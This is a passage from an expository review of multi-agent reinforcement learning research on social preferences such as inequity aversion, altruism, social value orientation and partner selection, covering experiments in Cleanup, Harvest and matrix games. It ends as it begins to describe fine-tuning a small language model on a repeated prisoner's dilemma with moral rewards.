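A's penalty continues at every step until the gap closes. The gap shrinks as A's old rewards fade, and it shrinks faster if the others start to eat. Any action by A that helps the others eat therefore reduces the penalty, so training can reinforce it. Hughes and colleagues also let every agent observe all the running sums.

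### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested the method in two sequential social dilemmas, each with five agents on a grid. A game lasts 1,000 steps, an apple gives a reward of 1, and each agent sees only a window of 15 by 15 squares around itself. In both games, an agent can fire a beam that fines another agent. A successful fine lowers the reward of the agent that gives it by 1 and the reward of the agent that receives it by 50.

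In Cleanup, apples grow in a field watered by a river some distance away. As waste builds up in the river, the apples grow more slowly, and each game starts with slightly too much waste for any to grow. An agent can leave the field to clean the river, but cleaning earns nothing, and the apples that grow as a result go to whoever is in the field. This makes Cleanup a public goods game in which agents contribute work instead of tokens.

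In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so the agents have to leave some uneaten to keep the supply going. At each step, an empty square has a 5% chance of growing an apple if three or more apples are nearby, 2% if there are two, 0.5% if there is one, and zero if there are none. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets a reward of 1 but destroys the patch for the rest of the game.

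Hughes and colleagues confirmed that these games are social dilemmas using the rewards of trained groups in which they forced some agents to cooperate or free-ride. In Harvest they forced cooperation by stopping some agents from picking apples in sparse areas, and in Cleanup they forced free-riding by stopping some agents from cleaning.

The learning method, an actor-critic, trains a policy and a critic together. The critic learns to estimate how much reward will follow from a given situation. The policy becomes more likely to choose an action that led to more reward than the critic estimated, and less likely to choose one that led to less. Agents that learned only from their own extrinsic reward did badly in both games.

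Hughes and colleagues objected to the alternative of rewarding every agent for the group's total because it would assume cooperation rather than explain how it arises among individuals. It also gives agents credit for rewards they did nothing to produce, a problem that gets worse as the group grows.

### Each penalty solves a different game

In Cleanup, the penalty for being ahead produced cooperation. When all five agents in a group had it, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste and the group collected far more apples. The penalty for being behind did not help. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes the penalty for being ahead as one of the first ways researchers found to get agents to cooperate in Cleanup.

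In Harvest, the pattern was reversed. Giving all five agents the penalty for being ahead helped only a little. The penalty for being behind helped much more, even when just one agent had it. That agent fined those who took too many apples, the others learned to take fewer, and the apples lasted longer.

The fines used up much of the gain, so the agents' total reward rose far less than the number of apples they ate. Each fine destroys 51 units of reward, as much as 51 apples provide, and Hughes and colleagues call the result "grossly inefficient". A designer who looked only at how well the apples lasted would miss most of this loss.

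### Why the penalties work where they do

In Cleanup, an agent that stays in the field earns more reward than any agent that is cleaning, and is penalized for it. It can quickly reduce the penalty by cleaning, because the others then have more apples to eat.

Hughes and colleagues also give a simplified argument about short-term payoffs, which shows why most of the group needs to have the penalty. Suppose that in the short term a defector earns *d*, a cooperator earns a smaller amount *c*, and *x* of the *n* agents cooperate. A defector is ahead of each cooperator by *d* − *c*, so in a large group the penalty reduces the defector's payoff to about

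*d* − β(*d* − *c*) × *x*/*n*.

A cooperator gets *c* without being ahead of anyone, so defecting is worse only if β × *x*/*n* is greater than 1. With β = 2, this requires at least half of the group to be cooperating already. When nearly everyone defects, a defector is ahead of almost nobody, and the penalty is too small to deter defection.

Agents with this penalty are also easy to exploit. An agent without it can stay in the field while the others clean, and nothing in the cleaners' training makes them stop that agent. Hughes and colleagues list this as a limitation, since cooperation in Cleanup depended on every agent in the group having the penalty.

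The penalty for being behind works by making fines worthwhile. For example, an agent in a group of five with α = 5 and no penalty for being ahead loses 5/4 × 20 = 25 at every step if its running sum is 20 below one other agent's. Fining that agent once takes 50 off its sum, which removes this penalty immediately. The fining agent gives up 1 unit of reward, plus at most 3.75 per step in new penalties because it has dropped 1 unit relative to the remaining three. It learns to fine whoever is ahead, which in Harvest is often an agent that has just taken too much, so it often punishes overharvesting without being programmed to.

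Such fines discourage overharvesting in Harvest because they come when and where it happens, and an agent can avoid them by eating less. In Cleanup, an agent may learn from a fine to avoid the agent that imposed it, but the fine doesn't make cleaning more rewarding. People in Fehr and Gächter's public goods experiment responded to punishment by contributing much more, but they had read the rules and knew what a contribution was. An agent in Cleanup has to discover cleaning by trial and error.

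In Harvest, the penalty for being ahead is a poor indicator of whether an agent is harvesting responsibly. Who is ahead depends on where the apples happen to be, and this changes quickly. An agent may receive a penalty after harvesting responsibly from a rich patch, or avoid one while destroying a sparse one.

Hughes and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to timing. Agents in both games struggle to work out which earlier action led to a later reward, a problem called temporal credit assignment, because the damage from selfish behaviour appears long after the gain. Inequality appears almost immediately, so a penalty on it can serve as an early warning. To test this explanation, they delivered the same penalties late. The benefit disappeared for both the penalty for being ahead in Cleanup and the penalty for being behind in Harvest.

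The agents are also a doubtful model of why people cooperate, because the penalties in these games partly make up for a learning method that is poor at connecting actions with distant consequences. People can learn about such consequences in other ways, such as being told that the apples will run out.

### Gridworld versions of the dictator game

Hughes and colleagues also compared their agents with people, though only loosely. They built three small games based on the dictator game, in which two agents collect apples in separate rooms and one of them can press a button:

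- In Dictate apples, all the apples start in the left room. The left agent's button moves every apple it has not yet eaten to the right room.
- In Give apples, the left room has twice as many apples as the right. The left agent's button adds apples to the right room at no cost to the left agent.
- In Take apples, the left room again has twice as many. The right agent's button removes the remaining apples from the left room, and the right agent gains nothing.

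A selfish agent has no reason to press any of these buttons, and the agents without penalties behaved accordingly. Agents penalized for being ahead pressed the button significantly more often in Dictate apples and Give apples. Those penalized for being behind pressed it in Take apples.

These results match human behaviour in direction but not in amount. Many people give something in dictator games, and some pay to reduce what others have. *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2022) combined 93 studies in which people could destroy others' earnings for no financial gain, and they did so in about 30% of decisions. In "money burning" games, the type most similar to Take apples, participants whom the experimenters had put at a disadvantage destroyed others' earnings more often.

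But the button in Dictate apples gives away everything that is left, so an agent can control its gift only by choosing when to press, whereas human dictators name an amount. Hughes and colleagues did not have people play the gridworld versions, and they did not fit the weights to human choices. Their tests show that the formula has its expected effects when adapted to longer games, but they do not show that the agents are as generous or as spiteful as people.

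### Training weights and human weights

Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022) found human averages of about 0.47 for α and 0.33 for β, based on 289 estimates from 40 articles. If the scales were the same, the agents' α would be about eleven times the human average and their β less than a sixth of it.

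β is not on the same scale in the two settings. In a one-shot game, a player is penalized once for a one-unit lead. With running sums, an agent is penalized at every step while the lead fades. If the sum shrinks by 2.5% per step, as in Wang and colleagues' work, an agent with a β of 0.05 that gets one apple ahead of everyone else is penalized 0.05, then 0.04875, and so on. If nobody else eats in the meantime, these penalties add up to 0.05/0.025 = 2, or somewhat less if later penalties are discounted. A β of 0.05 can therefore have as much effect as a β of almost 2 in a one-shot game. That is well above the human average and also above 1, the level at which people would throw money away to reduce their lead.

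The ratio of the two weights is easier to compare, because both apply to the same running sums. It is 100 to 1 for the agents and about 1.4 to 1 for people. This comparison is still rough. Hughes and colleagues reported the effects of the two penalties in separate groups of agents, so the best pair of weights may not describe any one agent. Human estimates also vary a lot, and about 40% of the α estimates that Nunnari and Pozzi collected were zero or negative.

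There is little reason to expect a match with human preferences. Hughes and colleagues chose the weights that produced the most cooperation. Wang and colleagues instead used a form of artificial evolution, which selected policies by each agent's own reward and the formulas for intrinsic reward by the whole group's reward. Both methods select for what works in a particular game, and neither uses data on human choices.

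### Equal rewards for unequal agents

The formula treats every difference in reward as unfair, but some differences aren't caused by the agents' behavior. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) trained ten agents in a version of Harvest where five earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. Agents in the lower group fall behind even if everyone harvests equally carefully.

The low-reward agents received such large inequity penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. The apples lasted, so the group did well on the usual measure of sustainability, even though half of its members had stopped taking part.

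Demir and colleagues addressed this by comparing each agent with its own record. They rescaled each agent's running sum so that its lowest value so far counted as 0 and its highest as 1, then calculated the penalties from the rescaled values. They also let the designer set stronger penalties for agents whose actions have more effect on the others. With these changes, both groups took part in the harvest and attacked each other less.

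The change also makes the agents equalise how close each comes to its own best, instead of how much each earns. If an agent that earns 0.5 per apple is as close to its own best as one that earns 1.5, the formula treats them as equal. Whether that is fair depends on why one agent earns less. If it has a harder job or worse equipment, people might well think it deserves more help, but the rescaled formula would hide its disadvantage.

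### Must agents see each other's rewards?

Hughes and colleagues' method also requires every agent to know what the others have earned. A simulation can provide this, but a company's negotiating program or a self-driving car has no direct access to another system's reward. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) raised this objection in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to influence what others do instead of comparing rewards, and this also increased the total reward in Cleanup and Harvest. But this training doesn't give agents a fairness preference, and they acknowledge that an agent might influence others in ways that don't help the agents being influenced.

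Demir and colleagues let agents exchange information when they can see each other and pass on what they know about agents that are out of view. These agents did about as well as agents with constant access to everyone's rewards. The method reduces how much information each agent needs, but it still depends on agents revealing how well they are doing, and a selfish agent would have a reason to lie.

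Mohamed and colleagues tried to remove the need to know other agents' rewards. Each agent learns a model that estimates its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applies the model to what another agent observed and did. If eating an apple gave it a reward of 1, it estimates that another agent that eats an apple also gets 1. It keeps a running sum of these estimates for each agent and uses it in place of the sum of true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues call the result a self-referenced social preference.

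They tested two ways of using the estimates:

- Self-Referenced Reward puts the estimated sums into the social formula and adds the result to the agent's reward, just as Hughes and colleagues did with true sums.
- Self-Referenced Advantage leaves the reward unchanged. It scores how much better or worse things went for the other agents than the learning agent's own critic would have expected, and it uses these scores to adjust how strongly training reinforces the agent's actions.

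Mohamed and colleagues also added a look-ahead to some versions of Self-Referenced Reward. A running sum counts only past rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river has a low total even if it is about to get plenty of apples. The look-ahead adds the future reward that the critic estimates from the other agent's current position.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, had already criticised inequity-averse agents for considering only past rewards. Their own agents used future rewards instead, and earned higher and more equal rewards than the original agents in both Cleanup and Harvest. But their formula also rewarded agents when others gained, so the improvement may not have come from using future rewards. The formula still required the true rewards of other agents.

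### Results with estimated rewards

In Escape Room, the first of Mohamed and colleagues' three games, at least three of five agents must pull a lever at the same time. Each agent that pulls it loses 1 point, and any agent at the door then gets 10. The highest possible total is 17, with three agents at the lever and two at the door. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. Inequity-averse agents reached 17 both when they saw the true rewards and when they used Self-Referenced Reward with the look-ahead.

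The table shows average results for five agents in Cleanup and seven in a version of Harvest. Mohamed and colleagues chose the settings on separate training runs and then ran each method eight more times. "Benevolence" is a formula that rewards an agent when the others' average outcome rises.

| Method | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: worst-off agent | Harvest: total | Harvest: worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
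| No social preference | 248 | 5.4 | 211 | 27.9 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 95.9 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion, Self-Referenced Reward with look-ahead | 1,353 | 251.5 | 271 | 0.3 |
| Inequity aversion, Self-Referenced Advantage | 590 | 39.5 | 212 | 26.7 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 1,530 | 0.0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Benevolence, Self-Referenced Advantage | 1,286 | 83.1 | 416 | 8.5 |

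In Cleanup, the best inequity-averse agents using estimated rewards split the total almost equally. The worst-off agent received about 19%, compared with an equal share of 20%, and each agent did roughly a fifth of the cleaning. With true rewards, the worst-off agent received only 10%. Benevolent agents with true rewards produced the largest total in the table, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning and one of them received nothing.

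Only the agents that estimated others' rewards had the look-ahead, which had doubled their total in Cleanup, so this comparison doesn't show that estimating rewards is better than knowing them. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that without the look-ahead, a strong penalty for being ahead makes agents stop eating, because an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning. Agents with true rewards therefore ended up with a weak penalty. The advantage of estimating also depended on group size. With three agents, those that saw the true rewards produced more (820 against 664) and left the worst-off agent with more (216 against 160). With seven, they produced far less (345 against 1,006).

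Self-Referenced Advantage worked poorly with inequity aversion and failed completely in Escape Room. The method never penalizes an agent for being ahead, so training does not push the agent to close the gap. It worked much better with benevolence, which does not depend on comparing agents.

### Where the method fails

Harvest was the hardest game. Agents with true rewards and inequity aversion collected almost nothing or fined each other, and a total reward as low as −1,935 is possible only with fines. The size of the loss varied greatly between runs. Hughes and colleagues had found that the same kind of agent harvested sustainably, but they used five agents, a different learning algorithm and different settings, so their success with punishment may not carry over to other versions of the game.

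The inequity-averse agents with estimates avoided this collapse, but they gained little over selfish agents and left the worst-off agent with almost nothing. Agents that ignored the others, and differed from the selfish agents only in the scale of their own reward, reached a higher total of 302, with 31 for the worst-off agent. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the large fines made it hard for the reward model to learn what other events were worth. With nine agents, the inequity-averse agents with estimates also collapsed, to a total of −5,735.

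The main experiments also let agents see the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues restricted the view to 15 by 15 squares, the size Hughes and colleagues had used, the agents that had shared evenly in Cleanup earned nothing. Their reward estimates were still accurate. The look-ahead caused the failure, because the critic misjudged the other agents' positions when it had only a small part of the map as input. Adding the look-ahead to agents with true rewards also reduced their total from 573 to zero. Benevolent agents with Self-Referenced Advantage still collected about 1,280.

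Even when the agents succeeded in Escape Room, they did not take turns pulling the lever. The same three agents pulled it in every episode and lost 1 each, while the other two earned 10 each. Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a record of estimated earnings across episodes, which made further gains worth less to an agent that had been ahead. The agents began to share the work, and the worst-off agent in one group of five went from losing 1 per episode to gaining about 1.3. The group's total fell from 17 to about 13 because the agents did not coordinate whose turn it was, so too few or too many often pulled the lever at once.

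Mohamed and colleagues have removed only part of the information problem. During training, each agent still receives everything that the others observe and do, which a competitor's system would be unlikely to share. The estimates also equal the true rewards only if all agents value the same things equally. In one test, two of five agents in Cleanup earned 2 per apple instead of 1. When inequity-averse agents used estimates, all five ate about the same number of apples, so those two earned about twice as much as the others. They could not detect this inequality, because an agent that earns 2 per apple also counts everyone else's apples at 2. Agents that saw the true rewards did not correct the difference either, perhaps because their penalty for being ahead was weak.

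## Altruistic weights and populations of unlike agents

A designer can also reward an agent directly when others gain, without comparing who has more. With two agents, the simplest formula is the plain altruism described earlier, a weighted average of their rewards:

*Uᵢ* = (1 − *a*) × *rᵢ* + *a* × *rⱼ*.

An agent with *a* = 0 is selfish, one with *a* = 0.5 counts both rewards equally, and one with *a* = 1 ignores its own. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) studied whether a designer who controls only one of the two agents can benefit from making it prosocial if its partner stays selfish.

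### How one prosocial agent changes what both learn

In a stag hunt, two players choose at the same moment whether to hunt a stag or forage for mushrooms. Foraging is safe. Hunting pays more if both players hunt, but a player who hunts alone gets hurt. In the simulations, joint hunting paid 2, foraging paid 1, and Peysakhovich and Lerer varied the payoff for hunting alone. Suppose it is −2:

| | The other hunts | The other forages |
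|---|---|---|
| **You hunt** | 2 each | −2 for you, 1 for the other |
| **You forage** | 1 for you, −2 for the other | 1 each |

Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player does best by cooperating if the other player cooperates, but it may not cooperate if it doubts that the other will. If it thinks the other will hunt with probability *p*, it expects 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) from hunting and 1 from foraging, so it hunts only if *p* is at least 75%.

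A player with *a* = 0.5 averages its own payoff and its partner's. Foraging while the partner hunts is now worth −0.5, because the partner gets hurt, and hunting alone is also worth −0.5. Hunting is the better choice when *p* is above 37.5%.

Now suppose both players start with *p* at 70% and adjust it after seeing what the other does. Two selfish players forage, become more pessimistic and never hunt. If one player is prosocial, it hunts from the start, and its selfish partner joins in if the partner's estimate passes 75% before the prosocial player's falls below 37.5%. Both then earn 2 instead of 1, so the prosocial player ends up with more money than if it had been selfish.

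Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in two-player stag hunts, raising either player's altruistic weight widens the range of starting beliefs that lead both to hunt the stag. In simulations with agents that learned by trial and error, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two.

The effect was less reliable in larger groups. Making the central agent prosocial helped a lot when five agents played in a star-shaped network, but a single agent had little influence when every agent played with every other. In another game, the agent that made the least effort determined what everyone received, and coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

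Whether one prosocial agent helps also depends on how easily agents discover cooperation by chance. In one gridworld, both agents got more if they left plants to mature. One prosocial agent helped because the other could easily learn to wait once the first did. In a gridworld stag hunt, the stag chased the nearest agent. An agent exploring at random usually met the stag alone and learned to avoid it, so one prosocial agent made little difference.

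### Social Value Orientation as an angle

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used Social Value Orientation (SVO) to train agents. They first calculated a reward angle, which describes how the group's rewards are actually divided:

*θ* = arctan(mean reward of the others / own reward).

If an agent's own reward is 10 and the others' mean is 5, the ratio is 0.5 and the angle is about 27°. Equal rewards give 45°, whatever their size. The angle is 0° when only the agent has received a reward and 90° when only the others have.

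Each agent also has a target angle, its SVO, and loses reward for any departure from it:

*Uᵢ* = *rᵢ* − *w* × |target angle − reward angle|,

where *w* sets the strength of the penalty. An agent with a target of 45° is about 18° off in this example. It could reduce the penalty by helping the others or by giving up some of its own reward. If the others' mean were 20 instead of 5, the angle would be 63° and the penalty would be just as large, because the agent would now be behind by the same ratio.

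Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used the angle differently:

*Uᵢ* = own reward × cos *θ* + mean reward of the others × sin *θ*.

Here *θ* is a fixed setting that determines how much weight an agent gives to its own reward and to the others' average reward. At 45° the weights are equal, so an agent with 10 whose partner has 5 scores about 10.6, the same as if it had 15 and its partner had nothing. This agent tries to raise the total, whereas McKee and colleagues' 45° agent also tries to equalise rewards. A slightly negative angle makes an agent competitive. At −15°, its score falls by about a quarter of the others' average gain.

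### What mixed populations learn

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches. For each game, they trained 12 uniform populations, in which every agent had the same target, either 0°, 45° or 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, drawing targets from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean between 15° and 75° and a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°.

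The table gives average total rewards and an equality score, which is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent gets everything.

| Population | HarvestPatch: total | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
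| Mixed, mean 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists (90°) produced a lot but shared it very unequally. Each agent could meet its target only through the others' gains, but some agents had to eat the apples to produce those gains. Most agents specialised in supporting the group, and a few specialised in eating. Mixed populations with a mean of 75° avoided much of this inequality, and in Cleanup they also produced more than three times as much.

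McKee and colleagues therefore compared median rewards, which are low when a few agents take most of the apples. In HarvestPatch, the median was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 and 4.2, respectively. They conclude that agents trained in mixed populations learn more general policies, because they meet groups with different mixes of agents and cannot settle into one narrow role.

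These comparisons do not isolate the effect of mixing, because no uniform population had a target of 60° or 75°, the averages at which mixed populations did best in Cleanup. Some of the apparent benefit of diversity may come from aiming for 75° instead of 90°. Mixed and uniform populations share only one average, 45°. At that average, the mixed populations earned slightly more in both games, but the gap in HarvestPatch was small compared with the variation between populations. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets went with slightly higher median rewards in HarvestPatch when the average target was high. McKee and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup.

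The targets produced recognisable differences in behaviour. McKee and colleagues examined one successful mixed population in each game over 100 episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch and kept further away from others, which spread the harvest across patches. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets cleaned more and left for the river while they could still see apples to eat. The agents were somewhat more selfish than their targets implied.

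People's preferences also vary, and McKee and colleagues cite work in psychology and economics which found that this variation helps human groups sustain cooperation. But their agents do not model any human population. The researchers did not base the target angles on measurements of people, and a population with a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5° consists almost entirely of strong altruists. They also used only angles from 0° to 90°, which leaves out competitive people, such as the participants in van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment who liked being ahead.

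### Training against varied partners

An agent that will meet unfamiliar partners might benefit from training with many kinds of partner. To test this, Madhushani and colleagues first trained groups of agents with different SVO angles, from −15° to 75° in the two-player games, and froze their policies. They then trained a new, purely selfish agent against these partners and tested it with partners it had never met. For comparison, they trained other agents against only selfish partners.

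Three of the games were gridworld versions of the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, in which each player wants to defect if the other cooperates but mutual defection is the worst outcome. Agents collected "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and the mix they held when they met determined their payoffs. The fourth was a five-player game in which some mushrooms feed the eater and others feed the rest of the group. Madhushani and colleagues scored each agent from 0 to 1, relative to the worst and best results in each test:

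| Game | Trained against varied SVO partners | Trained against selfish partners | Selfish agent without this extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Training with varied partners gave the best result in the table only in the stag hunt, by 0.02, based on three training runs. When Madhushani and colleagues added earlier, less skilled versions of the partners to the training, agents trained against the selfish group did better in all four games.

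In the stag hunt, selfish partners all learned to forage, so an agent trained against them learned to forage too, whoever it met. An agent trained against a varied group of hunters and foragers learned to hunt mainly with hunters. In Chicken, similar training taught agents to cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators. This worked well against a partner that always cooperated, but most of the test partners usually defected, so it brought little advantage overall.

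In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to defect against everyone. The SVO partners differed in how much they cooperated, but none changed its behaviour in response to the other player, so defecting was the best reply to all of them. Some of the test partners, however, played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. People often cooperate conditionally too, as Fischbacher and Gächter found in public goods games. An agent that will interact with people would need training partners that differ in how they respond to others, as well as in how generous they are.

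### Combining altruism with fairness

Adding others' rewards to an agent's own does not ensure that anyone shares. A formula that counts the total equally gives the same score whether one agent gets everything or both get half. Wei and colleagues combined altruism with a preference for balanced rewards, using a function that economists call constant elasticity of substitution. For two agents with positive rewards, it is

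*U* = ((1 − *a*) × own*^ρ* + *a* × other*^ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

With *ρ* = 1, this is the weighted average from the start of the section. As *ρ* falls, the score depends more on whichever agent has less. In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues used *a* = 0.7 and *ρ* = 0.2. The table shows how the score changes when two agents divide 15 units:

| Own reward, other's reward | Score with *ρ* = 1 | Score with *ρ* = 0.2 |
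|---|---|---|
| 15, 0 | 4.5 | 0.04 |
| 7.5, 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4, 11 | 8.9 | 8.3 |
| 0, 15 | 10.5 | 2.5 |

With *ρ* = 1, the agent does best by giving everything away. With *ρ* = 0.2, extreme splits score badly, and the best split is roughly 4 for the agent and 11 for the other, because the other agent's reward has a high weight. The agents applied the formula to future rewards.

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Cleanup and Harvest and compared them with selfish agents, agents that learned from the pair's average reward, and inequity-averse agents like those of Hughes and colleagues. They made Cleanup harder by having half of all cleaning attempts fail, and trained ten pairs with each method:

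| What the agents learned from | Total reward per step | Equality of rewards | Equality of cleaning work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| The pair's average reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

Both agents cleaned regularly in nine of the ten pairs with the combined formula, in two of the ten inequity-averse pairs, and in none of the others, where one agent cleaned while the other ate. In the ordinary game, where cleaning always succeeded, the combined formula led both agents to clean in only six of ten pairs.

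In Harvest, agents trained with the combined formula earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for those trained on the average reward, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity-averse agents. Equality was high with every method. The Harvest result is weaker evidence than the Cleanup result because Wei and colleagues report using a single random seed.

Wei and colleagues also varied altruism and fairness separately. In Cleanup, more altruism led the agents to clean more, but very strong altruism made their rewards and work unequal again. A stronger fairness preference evened out rewards and work without changing the total amount of cleaning much. In a five-agent version of Harvest, the fairness preference made little difference except at an extreme value, and even then the agents overharvested somewhat.

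The agents rarely punished free riders, which Wei and colleagues list as a limitation. All the agents in these experiments had the same formula, so the results do not show how they would fare with a selfish partner.

### When selfish partners exploit prosocial agents

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives each player 2, while a lone defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 1. Suppose an agent puts weight *a* on the other player's reward and 1 − *a* on its own. Against a defector, it values cooperating at 1 + 5*a* and defecting at 2, so it cooperates whenever *a* is above 0.2. The defector then gets 6 each time and has no reason to change. An inequity-averse agent would defect instead.

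Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with pairs of learners that played 10,000 rounds, repeating each pairing 100 times. Each moral agent learned from one of several rewards instead of its own payoff:

- A utilitarian agent received the sum of both payoffs.
- A deontological agent lost 5 for defecting against someone who had just cooperated.
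- A kind agent received 5 whenever it cooperated.
- An equality agent received more reward the closer the two payoffs were.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a selfish learner exploited the utilitarian, deontological and kind agents in 100% of runs. The deontological agent's rule allowed it to retaliate against a defector, but its reward gave it no incentive to. The equality agent protected itself by defecting whenever it met the selfish learner. But mutual defection also gives both players equal payoffs, and two equality agents defected against each other in half of the runs.

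Exploitation was less common when the game gave selfish players some reason to cooperate. In a version of Chicken, the three unconditional cooperators were exploited in 56% to 57% of runs. In the stag hunt, a selfish learner cooperated with them in just over 55% of runs. A prosocial partner can therefore make cooperation profitable for a selfish agent, but the agent may still not learn to cooperate.

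### Conditional cooperation and choice of partner

One remedy is to cooperate only with partners who also cooperate. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, trained an agent that predicts how its partner will respond to each possible action. To estimate what the partner stands to gain, the agent then swaps the two roles in its own estimate of future reward. Mohamed and colleagues similarly used an agent's own reward to estimate other agents' rewards.

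Morri and colleagues studied an agent that learns two policies. One adds the partner's estimated gain to the agent's own, and the other subtracts it, so that the agent will harm an uncooperative partner. The agent switches between them based on a running measure of the partner's cooperation. They tested the method in repeated matrix games, including the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt, and in a simplified version of Cleanup. They found that one such agent could get standard learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected.

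The method is so far limited to two players, because the agent has to know whom to punish. In a group of five, an agent that stopped cleaning the river would also hurt those who were still cleaning. Swapping roles also requires both players to have the same available actions and rank the outcomes the same way, though their rewards may differ in size.

Agents can instead leave partners who defect. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, analysed a population of selfish learners, each with its own probability of cooperating. A cooperating partner is worth *b* to an agent, and defecting always earns it an extra *c*. Two players stay together only if both cooperate; otherwise the agent draws a new partner at random. Over two rounds, the advantage of cooperating is

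*b* × (variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population) − 2*c*.

If everyone cooperates half the time, the variance is zero and keeping a partner has no value, because a new one would be just as good. If half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and the rest 10%, the variance is 0.16, and cooperating is the better choice when *b* is more than 12.5 times *c*. Longer episodes make cooperation easier to sustain. Russell and colleagues proved that enough initial variety moves the population towards cooperation, though on average never to full cooperation. With random partners, the population ends up defecting.

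Their selfish agents benefit from keeping cooperative partners, but a moral agent may have other reasons for choosing a partner. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) studies populations of 16 agents, with eight agents of one type and one agent of each of eight other types. The types included selfish agents, the four moral types above and their four antisocial opposites. Each agent saw everyone's last move, chose a partner and played a prisoner's dilemma with that partner.

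Prosocial agents generally earned less than selfish or antisocial ones. Deontological agents did worst, because they learned to choose defectors as partners. Their reward penalised them only for defecting against a cooperator, so playing with a defector was the safest way to avoid the penalty. The antisocial agents learned to choose the deontological agents in return and exploited them.

Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority had the highest cooperation rates, around 70%. But the selfish agent cooperated most when the majority valued equality, in close to 40% of its games, compared with about 10% late in training among utilitarians. The equality agents cooperated only about 40% of the time, and their population reached equal payoffs as often by mutual defection as by mutual cooperation.

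## Fine-tuning language models on moral and economic objectives

The agents in the previous two sections learned to play from reward alone, but a language model may cooperate or give a textbook answer before anyone has given it a moral objective. Researchers have added such objectives in two main ways. They either reward the model for moves that satisfy a formula, or calculate the best moves and train the model to imitate them.

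### Reinforcement learning with a moral reward

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model that Google released in 2024, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used rewards like those they had earlier given to simpler learners. In the game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

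The prompt gave the payoffs and both players' previous moves, then asked for the move that would achieve the highest score. It never named the game, and it called the moves "action1" (cooperate) and "action2" (defect), so that the model could not simply recall what textbooks say about the prisoner's dilemma. Each model learned from one of four rewards:

| Reward | What the model received after each move |
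|---|---|
| Selfish | its own payoff |
| Rule-based (deontological) | −3 for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Utilitarian | its own payoff plus the opponent's |
| Mixed | its own payoff, minus 3 for breaking the rule |

Any answer other than the two permitted moves earned −6.

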